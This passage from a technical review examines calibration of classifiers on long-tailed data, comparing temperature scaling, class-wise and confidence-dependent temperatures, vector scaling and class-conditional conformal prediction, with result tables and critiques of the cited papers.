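$$\text{max-ECE} = \max_k \text{ECE}_k, \qquad \text{average ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{ECE}_k$$

In the example, both are 0.08 with one temperature and 0.02 with separate temperatures. The average gives classes the network rarely predicts the same weight as those it predicts often.

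The overall ECE can be far lower than the max-ECE. When Zhao and colleagues randomized 30% of the labels in half of CIFAR-100's classes, the temperature-scaled network had an overall ECE of 3.64% and a max-ECE of 32.74%. Some of that difference is noise, because the maximum is the worst of 100 estimates, each based on few predictions, and would be well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes and more test images for each, the two figures were 3.69% and 13.85%.

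Other researchers use measures that cover the probabilities of all classes, including those the network doesn't predict. *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (2021) describes two, static calibration error (SCE) and adaptive calibration error (ACE). SCE bins each class's probabilities separately, and ACE also puts the same number of predictions in every bin.

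Both average over all the classes, so they are less suited to rare classes than they sound. Averaging also makes the numbers small. Each image's class probabilities add up to 1, as do the class frequencies, so SCE can't exceed 2 divided by the number of classes. With 100 classes, the worst possible SCE is 2%, and a serious error in one rare class barely changes the score.

### Validation data with few rare examples

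Zhao and colleagues used a balanced validation set, which practitioners usually don't have. They usually set aside part of the training data for validation, so the validation set is as imbalanced as the training set.

With 1,000 dogs and 100 otters in the validation set, the best temperature for the otter network is about 0.65 instead of 1.15. Most of the validation examples are dogs that the network labels correctly with confidence 0.93, and the loss on them falls if the network becomes more confident. On the balanced test set, a temperature of 0.65 would raise the overall confidence gap from +0.14 to +0.21.

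Chen and Su studied this mismatch by calibrating on long-tailed validation sets and testing on balanced data. The table shows the ECE, in percent, after ordinary temperature scaling and after their weighted version. The CIFAR models are 32-layer ResNets, and the ImageNet-LT model is a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Weighted temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, imbalance factor 10 | 8.39 | 2.23 | 1.00 |
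| CIFAR-10-LT, imbalance factor 50 | 17.36 | 7.65 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, imbalance factor 100 | 21.79 | 12.24 | 9.84 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 10 | 20.38 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| ImageNet-LT | 10.18 | 6.72 | 3.45 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, ordinary temperature scaling left 27% of the error at a factor of 10, 44% at 50 and 56% at 100, as expected if the mismatch between validation and test data were the cause. The weights helped in every row, although ordinary temperature scaling did slightly better (0.23% against 0.36%) on a long-tailed version of the MNIST digit dataset with a factor of 10.

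### How the weights work

Chen and Su calculate the weights from the features that the last layer receives:

1. They fit a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, to the training features of each class.
2. For each rare class, they measure how close its Gaussian is to that of every common class. In CIFAR-100-LT, for example, "girl" and "boy" are the closest common classes to "woman".
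3. They move the centre and spread of the rare class's Gaussian slightly towards an average of the common classes, in which the closest ones count most. The usual setting gives the common classes a share of 0.2%.
4. They weight each rare validation example by its probability density under the moved Gaussian divided by its density under the original one, and keep the result between 0.3 and 5. Examples of common classes have a weight of 1.
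5. They fit a single temperature to the weighted examples.

Suppose there is only one feature, and the moved Gaussian has the same centre but is 20% wider. An example at the centre gets a weight of 0.83, one at two standard deviations gets 1.54, and one at three gets 3.30. Examples far from the centre are more likely to be misclassified, so the extra weight on them pushes the temperature up.

These weights don't make the validation set resemble a balanced one. In CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, that would take a weight of about 25 for every example of the rarest class and 0.25 for every example of the most common one. Chen and Su's weights leave out class frequencies altogether, and most of them are close to 1. What they adjust is the distribution of images within each rare class, which shouldn't differ between the two datasets if the images removed to create the imbalance were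 a random selection. (The adjustment may still be useful, since a Gaussian fitted to a few training images is probably a poor description of new ones.)

The method seems to work mainly because it raises the temperature. The fitted temperature rises as the rare classes borrow more from the common ones. With a share of 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the ECE at a factor of 100 fell to 6.97%. When Chen and Su ignored similarity and let each rare class borrow equally from all common classes, the ECE was 8.10%. Ordinary temperature scaling gave 12.24%, so almost four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which classes resemble each other.

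The right share depends on the dataset. At a factor of 10, borrowing more than 0.3% made the network underconfident. Chen and Su show this on the balanced test set, but anyone with labelled, balanced images for choosing the share could use them to fit the temperature directly.

### Do class probabilities stay the same when class frequencies change?

Chen and Su's derivation assumes that an image has the same class probabilities in the long-tailed and the balanced data. *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (2024) derives a general formula that shows what this would require. With $p$ for the long-tailed data and $q$ for the balanced data, the probability of class $y$ for image $x$ is

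$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\kappa(x)} \cdot \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \cdot \frac{q(x \mid y)}{p(x \mid y)} \cdot p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $\kappa(x)$ is the same for all classes and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next factor is the change in the class's frequency, and the one after it is the change in how typical the image is of that class.

The probabilities would stay the same only if the last two changes cancelled out. If otters went from a tenth of the photographs to half, the blurry brown animal would have to become nine times less typical of otters, relative to dogs. Removing photographs at random has no such effect. *Fractal Calibration* instead assumes that the images within each class stay the same, which it considers reasonable when the training and test data come from the same dataset. This assumption, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls label shift,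 fits the long-tailed benchmarks much better than Chen and Su's.

Under label shift, the right correction is to multiply each class's probability by the factor by which its frequency changed, which a temperature can't do. Suppose 60% of the training photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes, and a network that has correctly learned the training probabilities assigns a photograph the following probabilities.

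| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Network's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Correct probability on balanced data | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

On balanced data, the most likely answer is "fox". With temperature scaling, the network still predicts "cat" with a confidence of at least one third, so it remains overconfident by at least 12 percentage points at any temperature.

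*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) tested the correction on a simple linear classifier after a change in class frequencies. The classifier's probabilities were clearly wrong without the correction but almost perfectly calibrated with it, whether the new frequencies were known or estimated. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) found that networks trained and validated on long-tailed data had lower accuracy and higher calibration error when moved to balanced data, as expected.

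Temperature scaling is still useful alongside the correction. According to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), the correction is reliable only if the network is calibrated on the training distribution, and a network that has memorized its training images usually isn't. One remedy is to fit a temperature on the long-tailed validation set, which has the same class frequencies as the training set, and then correct for the frequencies in the test set. The temperature reduces the general overconfidence, and the correction removes the bias towards common classes.

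Chen and Su knew that their test sets were balanced, so they could have tried this, but it isn't among the seven alternatives in their tables. It would probably have been harder to beat than those seven. For TabPFN, even the first step may be unnecessary, since McDowell and colleagues found it biased towards the common class but not overconfident in general.

### Temperatures that depend on confidence

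A newer approach keeps the order of the logits but gives each prediction its own temperature. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, base it on how a prediction's confidence ranks among those in the validation set:

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of validation examples with the same or lower confidence, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers chosen to minimise the NLL on the validation set. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the least confident predictions get a temperature of about 3, those in the middle get 2, and the most confident get 1.

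The method (QaTS) did very well on CIFAR-100-LT. The table shows the ECE in percent on the two versions of the dataset. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Imbalance factor | Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 19.53 | 19.23 | 3.76 |
| 10 | ViT-B | 24.12 | 24.18 | 3.50 |
| 100 | ResNet-50 | 48.64 | 44.27 | 5.06 |
| 100 | ViT-B | 52.51 | 49.15 | 8.37 |

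The results for ordinary temperature scaling look suspiciously poor. At an imbalance factor of 10, it removed almost none of the ResNet-50's error, but in Chen and Su's experiment it reduced a smaller ResNet's error from 20.38% to 2.50%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also report ECE computed with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. By this measure, the ResNet-50's ECE after ordinary temperature scaling is 11.21% at a factor of 10 and 28.81% at a factor of 100, far below the figures in the table. The figures for the uncalibrated network and for QaTS are the same by both measures. Changing the bins is unlikely to affect one method so much and the others not at all, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. QaTS may therefore have less of an advantage over temperature scaling than the table suggests, though it improves greatly on the uncalibrated network by either measure.

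In the long-tailed data, Chakraborty and colleagues found the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy among predictions of medium confidence. They attribute this to classes of medium size, but they don't show results by class. QaTS's temperature falls steadily as confidence rises, so the method isn't designed to target these predictions. They tried a more flexible version, whose temperature follows a line with up to ten segments, but this raised the ViT-B's ECE at a factor of 100 from 8.37% to 8.76%, probably because it overfitted the validation data.

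Setting the temperature by confidence doesn't separate common classes from rare ones. QaTS would give the same temperature to both diagnoses in Gupta and Ramdas's example, although their confidence of 0.6 is far too high for one and far too low for the other. The otter network's correct "otter" labels have confidence 0.75 and should have more, while its wrong "dog" labels have confidence 0.70 and should have less. QaTS would give them almost the same temperature too.

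Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, propose SMART, which uses a neural network with 49 parameters to set each sample's temperature from the difference between its two highest logits. They train the network to minimise a smoothed version of the overall ECE instead of the NLL, because they found that the NLL can keep falling while calibration gets worse. But overconfidence on some classes can cancel out underconfidence on others in the overall ECE, so minimising it could make calibration worse on individual classes.

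Their results on balanced CIFAR-100 show a hint of this. SMART cut a ResNet-50's ECE by 94%, from 17.53% to 0.99%. Class-wise ECE, which is calculated much like SCE, fell by only 45%, from 0.38% to 0.21%. Some of the remaining class-wise error may be noise, but calibration for individual classes clearly improved less than the overall ECE suggests.

Both papers also report good results on ImageNet-LT, but these are probably weak evidence about rare classes. The uncalibrated ResNet-50 in the SMART paper has an accuracy of 76.16% and an ECE of 3.65% on ordinary ImageNet, and 76.04% and 3.63% on ImageNet-LT. A network trained on the small, long-tailed version should be much less accurate. The SMART team used standard pretrained networks, which had presumably been trained on all of ImageNet, with roughly 1,300 images for most classes. In the QaTS paper, the uncalibrated ResNet-50 has an ECE of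 3.71% on both datasets, which suggests that it was also trained on all of ImageNet. Chen and Su did train their ResNet-50 on long-tailed data, and its ECE before calibration was 10.18%.

Of the papers that test these temperature methods, only the one by Zhao and colleagues shows calibration error for small classes separately, and only in a plot of a few classes. Chen and Su report averages over all classes, as do the QaTS and SMART papers. QaTS cuts the ECE on CIFAR-100-LT from 48.64% to 5.06%, but the network could still be overconfident when it predicts common classes and underconfident when it predicts rare ones, because these errors can offset each other when they fall into the same bins.

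## How much validation data class-specific calibration needs

If common and rare classes need different temperatures, one can fit a separate temperature for each class. But validation sets are usually as imbalanced as training sets, so the classes that most need their own temperature have the fewest examples to fit it on. A tenth of CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, set aside for validation, would contain 50 images of the most common class and, on average, half an image of the rarest.

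Suppose a network is right 70% of the time when it predicts a certain class. The accuracy measured on $n$ such predictions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / n}$.

| Validation predictions of the class | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 500 | 2 |

As a rough rule, a separate correction beats a shared one only if the class's confidence gap differs from the average by more than the standard error. A class that differs by 10 percentage points needs about 21 predictions to meet this condition.

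### One temperature for each predicted class

Class-wise temperature scaling, as Zhao and colleagues propose it, has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on the validation set and sort the images by predicted label.
2. For each label, find the temperature that minimises the NLL on its images.
3. For a new image, take the temperature that belongs to the predicted class and divide all the logits by it.

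The method divides all of an image's logits by the same number, so it never changes the prediction. It gives these results for the otter network on 100 dogs and 100 otters.

| Network's label | Fitted temperature | Accuracy | Gap before | Gap with one temperature | Gap with separate temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.39 | 0.61 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| Otter | 0.33 | 0.89 | −0.16 | −0.18 | +0.05 |

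The "otter" labels improve a lot and the "dog" labels only a little. Sixty of the "dog" labels belong to otters, and with two classes no temperature can lower their confidence below 0.5. Minimising the NLL also doesn't force the average confidence to equal the accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that chooses each class's temperature so that the two match on the validation data. For the "dog" labels, that would take a temperature of about 4.

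Both versions need enough predictions of each class. One in nine "otter" labels is wrong, so if the validation set contained only five, there would be a 55% chance that all five were correct. With 50 labels, the chance that all were correct would be about 0.3%. If they were all correct, the NLL would keep falling as the temperature approached zero, and the network would become completely certain of every "otter" label, including the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues set no lower limit on the temperature in their experiments, so nothing in the method prevents this.

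### How the error grows with the number of classes

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the fitted temperatures can be than the best possible ones. With high probability, the average loss on new images predicted as any given class exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(1 + 4(\alpha_+ - \alpha_-)\sqrt{n}\,L_f L_c\right)}{p_{\min}\,n}} + 12\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_{\min}\,n}}$$

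Here $n$ is the size of the validation set, and $p_{\min}$ is the share of predictions that go to the least-predicted class. The numbers $\alpha_-$ and $\alpha_+$ are the smallest and largest allowed values of $1/T$. The constant $L_f$ limits the size of the logits, $L_c$ limits how quickly the loss can change, and $\delta$ controls the probability that the bound fails.

The error depends mainly on $p_{\min}n$, the expected number of validation predictions for the least-predicted class. If the network predicts all $K$ classes about equally often, $p_{\min}$ is about $1/K$ and the error grows as $\sqrt{K/n}$. A network with 100 classes then needs ten times as much validation data as one with 10 for the same error. A long-tailed validation set has to be larger still. If the rarest class receives one prediction in 2,000, even 10,000 validation images provide only five predictions for fitting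 its temperature.

The bound describes how the error shrinks with more data, but it isn't a practical guide to how much data to collect. The proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1, yet with 100 classes and $\delta$ contributing a total failure probability of 5%, the second term alone stays above 1 until each class has about 1,200 predictions. The NLL, which Zhao and colleagues minimise, doesn't meet this assumption because it has no upper limit. They also apply the bound to max-ECE, but the bound requires a loss that can be computed separately for each image, and ECE can't be.

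### Tying the temperatures together

To steady the temperatures of small classes, one can tie them to a shared value. Zhao and colleagues write $\alpha_k$ for the number that multiplies the logits of images predicted as class $k$, which is $1/T_k$, and require

$$|\alpha_k - \alpha_0| \le \Gamma$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a shared multiplier fitted at the same time. If $\alpha_0$ is 0.6 and $\Gamma$ is 0.1, every class's temperature has to lie between 1.43 and 2. Setting $\Gamma$ to zero gives ordinary temperature scaling, and an unlimited $\Gamma$ leaves the classes independent.

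If the class temperatures are tied tightly enough, the bound on the average loss over all classes shrinks as $\sqrt{1/n}$, apart from logarithms, regardless of the number of classes; otherwise it shrinks as $\sqrt{K/n}$. For 5,000 validation images, logit vectors of length up to 10 and an $L_c$ of 1, the faster rate requires $\Gamma$ to be below about 0.0002, which amounts to using one temperature. Tying the temperatures loosely helps little according to the bound, since lowering $\Gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces its main term by only about a fifth.

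A moderate tie probably helps more than that in practice, because it rules out temperatures near zero. Zhao and colleagues didn't use any tying in their experiments, so their results don't show how well it works.

Several classes can also share a temperature. Zhao and colleagues suggest grouping classes that have similar sizes or similar amounts of label noise, and MOVAL can group classes that the network predicts about equally often. Ten classes with five validation predictions each would then have 50 between them. This works if the classes in a group are miscalibrated in the same way, which similar size alone doesn't guarantee.

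### Vector scaling

Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested alongside temperature scaling, gives each class its own multiplier $a_k$ and its own added constant $b_k$:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{a_k z_k + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j z_j + b_j}}$$

Vector scaling has 200 parameters to fit on CIFAR-100, compared with 100 for class-wise temperature scaling. Unlike class-wise temperature scaling, it can change the network's prediction, because it scales each of an image's logits separately. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 2.0 and a multiplier of 0.8, while "dog" has a logit of 1.8 and a multiplier of 1.0. The scaled logits are 1.6 for cat and 1.8 for dog, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog".

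Vector scaling can change which class the network predicts, which can help when class frequencies change. Correcting for such a change means adding a constant to each class's logit, and vector scaling can learn those constants from validation data with the new frequencies. It could relabel some of the 60 otters that the otter network classifies as dogs, while class-wise temperature scaling can only lower the network's confidence in those predictions.

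Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained with 30% random labels in half of the classes. The table shows the max-ECE, the highest ECE of any predicted class, in percent.

| Dataset | Validation images per class | Uncalibrated | One temperature | Class-wise temperatures | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 36.83 | 32.74 | 23.70 | 18.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 21.09 | 13.85 | 5.46 | 4.37 |

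Vector scaling did best on both datasets by this measure and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.53% to 72.82%. It raised accuracy on the cleanly labelled classes but lowered it on the noisy ones, which were already less accurate. Zhao and colleagues warn that such changes may be undesirable where fairness matters.

Class-wise temperatures reduced the max-ECE by 36% on CIFAR-100 and by 74% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to CIFAR-10 being simpler and easier to overfit. Another possible explanation is that CIFAR-10 had ten times as many validation images per class. It also had ten times as many test images per class, which makes its max-ECE less noisy.

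### Small classes with a balanced validation set

In an experiment more relevant to rare classes, Zhao and colleagues kept only 5% of the training images for half of the CIFAR-100 classes. Compared with the uncalibrated network, class-wise temperature scaling improved calibration for both small and large classes, whereas a single temperature made it worse for the small ones. Class-wise scaling also had a lower max-ECE than a single temperature at every level of undersampling they tried, and a much lower average ECE across classes.

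These results come from a balanced validation set with 50 images of every class. The small classes had about 23 training images each, so Zhao and colleagues had about twice as many images for calibrating a small class as for training it. In practice, someone with 73 labelled photographs of a rare animal would put most of them into the training set. If the validation set had been as imbalanced as the training set, it would have contained two or three images of each small class, and the network would have misclassified some of those.

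MOVAL's tests on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT have the same limitation, because the training sets are long-tailed but the validation sets aren't. MOVAL estimates a network's accuracy on unlabelled images from its confidence. Across these two datasets and photographs of skin lesions, class-specific temperatures reduced the average error of the estimate only from 7.33 to 7.06 percentage points. They help more when rare classes make up more of the test data. On a test set with only the two rarest CIFAR-10-LT classes, MOVAL's class-specific methods reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. MOVAL also doesn't fit a temperature for a class if the validation set has no examples of it or the network never predicts it there. This would affect many classes in a long-tailed validation set.

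### Temperatures set from class counts

Islam and colleagues avoid the shortage of validation data by calculating the differences between classes from the training set. They fit one temperature $T$ in the ordinary way and then set

$$T_k = T + 0.1\,\frac{n_k}{n_{\max}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training images of class $k$ and $n_{\max}$ is the number in the largest class. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, $T$ was 2.01, so the temperatures ranged from 2.02 for the rarest class to 2.11 for the most common one.

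The method divides each class's logit by that class's temperature, as vector scaling does, so it can change predictions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on the three datasets. A single temperature lowered the ECE by 5 to 29 points, and using the class counts lowered it by a further 0.4 to 1.3.

Those gains are modest, but they require almost no data, since the only extra number to choose is the 0.1. Islam and colleagues say they found it by experiment but don't say which images they used. The formula also relies on common classes being the overconfident ones. On a test set with the same class proportions as the training set, labels for the rare class "otter" can be overconfident instead, and the formula would then correct in the wrong direction.

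### Combining classes with similar confidence

*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* addresses the problem that temperatures fitted to a few examples of a rare class don't generalize to new ones. The method fits a temperature for each class. It also sorts all images by confidence, divides them into equal-sized bins and fits a temperature for each bin, so an image of a rare class can share a temperature with images of common classes with similar confidence. The final temperature for each image is a blend of its class and bin temperatures.

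On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the method lowered the ECE from 32.8% to 2.61%. Most of that improvement doesn't require two sets of temperatures, or even class-specific ones. The table gives the ECE (%) for each part of the method.

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | Uncalibrated | One temperature | One per class | One per confidence bin | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
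| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 9.23 | 3.78 | 2.59 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 24.8 | 7.46 | 2.11 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 18.0 | 4.29 | 3.78 | 1.90 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 32.8 | 3.66 | 4.01 | 3.49 | 2.61 |

Using a separate temperature for each class worked much better than using a single temperature on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, but slightly worse on CIFAR-100-LT with the same factor. A shortage of data per class could explain the difference, because CIFAR-100-LT divides a similar number of images among ten times as many classes.

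The comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons, however. The combined method raised accuracy in the last row from 38.57% to 42.33%, and higher accuracy reduces overconfidence on its own. The paper also describes fitting the temperatures on the training set. If the network had learned from those same images, it would classify most of them correctly, and the fit should have made it more confident instead of less. The good results suggest that the fit used other images, but the paper doesn't report how many.

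### Class-wise reduced calibration

Panchenko and colleagues use the term "reduced calibration" for adjusting only the confidence in the predicted class. This needs less data than transforming all the class probabilities because it learns a curve with one input. But it applies the same curve to every class, so class-wise reduced calibration fits a separate curve for each predicted class.

They tested it on the same random forest as the reduced version, using four calibration methods. Beta calibration fits a flexible curve, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The table shows how each variant changed the calibration error compared with the ordinary version of the same method.

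| Method | ECE, class-wise | ECE, class-wise reduced | Class-wise error, class-wise | Class-wise error, class-wise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −3% | +368% | −9% | +166% |
| Beta calibration | −52% | −50% | −22% | −5% |
| Isotonic regression | −25% | −52% | −14% | −12% |
| Histogram binning | −19% | −33% | −15% | −12% |

Fitting each class separately helped in every case. Adding the reduction lowered the ECE further for isotonic regression and histogram binning, and kept most of the improvement in class-wise error, which the reduction alone had increased. But it badly hurt temperature scaling, apparently because of how this forest's confidences were distributed.

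This test had plenty of data. Each round of fitting used 25,000 examples, and about 2,500 of them came from the rarest of the five classes. Results were more mixed for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, which is balanced but had only about 750 calibration images per class. Fitting a separate temperature for each class lowered the network's ECE by 13%, but fitting separate isotonic curves raised it by 38%. An isotonic curve can have many steps, so it needs far more data than a temperature does. For a class with 20 validation predictions, a single number is probably the most one should try to fit.

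### Ten minutes of bird song

Schwinger and colleagues tested class-specific calibration on bird recordings with a realistically small amount of data. They fitted the parameters for each species on the first ten minutes of each test set and measured calibration on the rest. The models process five-second clips, so ten minutes contain 120 clips for up to 132 species.

They compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit. The table shows the average predicted probability minus the actual frequency, in percentage points, for AudioProtoPNet on four of the test sets.

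| Test set | Before | Temperature for each species | Platt scaling for each species |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | +11.74 | −0.88 | −0.52 |
| PER | +6.16 | −1.56 | −0.03 |
| UHH | −1.20 | −2.96 | −0.72 |
| HSN | +1.13 | −4.39 | −0.46 |

Separate temperatures improved most combinations of model and test set, by up to 97%, but made some worse. The largest relative loss (−288%) was on HSN, where the error was small to begin with. Platt scaling improved nearly every combination, by up to 100%, even though it has twice as many parameters to fit with so little data. It can shift all of a species' probabilities up or down, which is often the correction needed, whereas a temperature always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

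Ten minutes of recordings from the test site also worked better for calibration than six hours from a different site. When Schwinger and colleagues fitted shared parameters on POW, a separate set of recordings, the error of some models on other test sets increased as much as tenfold.

It is surprising that 120 clips were enough, since many species probably didn't sing in any of them. The best fit for a species that never sings in the calibration clips would always give it a probability of zero. The fitting procedure may have prevented this by accident, because its 1,000 small steps could move each parameter by only about 1 in total. That limit kept every species close to its starting point, which has much the same effect as tying.

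The results provide little information about rare species because the score gives more weight to species with more recordings, and opposite errors for different species can cancel out. Schwinger and colleagues suggest calibrating rare species separately, one by one or as a group, but they didn't test this.

### Prediction sets for rare classes

Conformal prediction also needs validation data for each class, but the amount is easier to calculate. To build sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, it scores each example in a calibration set as 1 minus the predicted probability of its true label. With 100 examples, the threshold is the 91st-smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new example contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.3.

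The 90% is an average over all examples. A class-conditional version (also called Mondrian) uses a separate threshold for each label, computed only from calibration examples with that true label. It can be applied without knowing a new example's true label, because it checks each possible label against that label's threshold.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, compared the two versions on chemical compounds. Virtual screening uses a model to predict properties such as toxicity, so that chemists can decide which compounds to test in the laboratory. The models in this comparison were random forests trained on four two-class datasets, with a 90% target, and the results were averaged over ten random splits of the data.

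| Dataset | Share of the rare class | Coverage of the rare class, one threshold | Shortfall, percentage points | Coverage of the rare class, separate thresholds | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 89.4% | 0.6 | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 25.2 | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 (cell stress) | 16% | 38.9% | 51.1 | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
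| ClinTox (toxicity in trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 85.8 | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

With one threshold, the overall coverage on BBBP was 90.2%, which looks fine. The average hides the problem because each point of extra coverage for the common class pays for several missing points in the rare one:

$$\text{rare-class shortfall} = \frac{\pi_{\text{common}}}{\pi_{\text{rare}}} \times \text{common-class surplus}$$

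On BBBP, the common class was 3.26 times as frequent and had 98.1% coverage, a surplus of 8.1 points, so the formula gives a shortfall of 26.4 points. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov say that this predicts the failure from class shares alone, but the formula also requires measuring the surplus. Class shares alone do limit the shortfall. Because the surplus can't exceed 10 points, the shortfall on Tox21 can't exceed 51.8, and it came very close. On ClinTox, toxic compounds make up less than 10% of the data, so the sets could omit "toxic" every time and still reach the target.

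A well-calibrated model can still have low coverage of a rare class, because coverage is measured separately for each true label. The random forest's coverage was low even though its ECE on BBBP was only 0.041. A graph neural network and a pretrained chemical language model also covered too few of the rare compounds on BBBP, at 63.3% and 72.4%, and separate thresholds raised both to about 90%.

Separate thresholds make the prediction sets less specific. With two classes, a set that contains both labels doesn't distinguish between them, and an average size of 1.75 means that about three-quarters of the ClinTox compounds got such a set. Many of these sets go to compounds in the common class. On BBBP, 13% of the rare compounds received both labels, which implies that about 30% of the common ones did, because the method has to add the rare label to many common compounds to catch more of the rare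 ones.

### How many examples a threshold needs

*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum number of calibration examples per class as $1/\alpha - 1$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. Each class therefore needs at least 9 examples for a 90% coverage target, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. A class with fewer gets an infinite threshold, so it appears in every prediction set.

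The minimum guarantees 90% coverage only on average over many possible calibration sets. With nine examples, the coverage a hospital gets varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 points. Small calibration sets can also push the expected coverage above 90%. ClinTox had about 28 calibration examples of toxic compounds, so the threshold was the 27th-smallest of 28 scores, which gives an expected coverage of 27/29, or 93.1%. This explains most of the excess over 90% in the table, although Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov attribute the excess to the small number of toxic test compounds.

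With thousands of classes, many will have fewer validation examples than the minimum. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, let classes with similar scores share a threshold. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this typically gave better coverage within each class and better set sizes than existing methods. Classes with too few examples to join a cluster use a threshold computed from all the data, which doesn't protect coverage within the rarest classes. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that on long-tailed datasets of plant and animal photographs, existing methods gave either small sets that often missed rare species or extremely large sets. One compromise they propose is to set each class's threshold between its own and the shared one, much like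 tying temperatures across classes.

### When the calibration data comes from another hospital

Having enough calibration examples doesn't help if they differ from the cases the model is later used on. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) tested four models that match medical images with written descriptions of diseases. They calibrated the models on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others, ISIC 2019 and PAD-UFES-20, with a coverage target of 95%.

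On ISIC 2019, with one of the models, an existing method that adapts its threshold to similar images covered 96.4% of all cases but only 77.0% of cases of actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. With ordinary class-conditional thresholds, coverage of the worst-covered disease still averaged only 80.9% over the four models, because their guarantee depends on new images of a disease resembling the calibration images. The disease with the worst coverage varied with the model and the test collection, and it wasn't always one that was rare in the calibration data.

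Akhtar and Tanveer therefore use measured coverage instead of class size to choose which classes to protect. Their method, CALCoDe, uses validation data to find diseases with coverage below 90%, and adds any disease with too few validation examples to judge. It then uses different data to compute separate thresholds for these diseases, and applies them wherever they are more lenient than the usual threshold. It also refers unfamiliar images to a doctor.

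For actinic keratosis, coverage rose from 77.0% to 97.0%. Averaged over the four models, CALCoDe reached 97.0% coverage on ISIC 2019 for the disease with the lowest coverage, but its sets contained an average of 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses, and it referred 13% of the images to a doctor. On PAD-UFES-20, which has ordinary clinical photographs instead of close-ups taken through a skin microscope, it referred 32% of the images, and its sets for the rest averaged 4.99 of the five possible diagnoses. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that the models couldn't tell the diseases apart well enough in these photographs, which adjusting thresholds can't fix.
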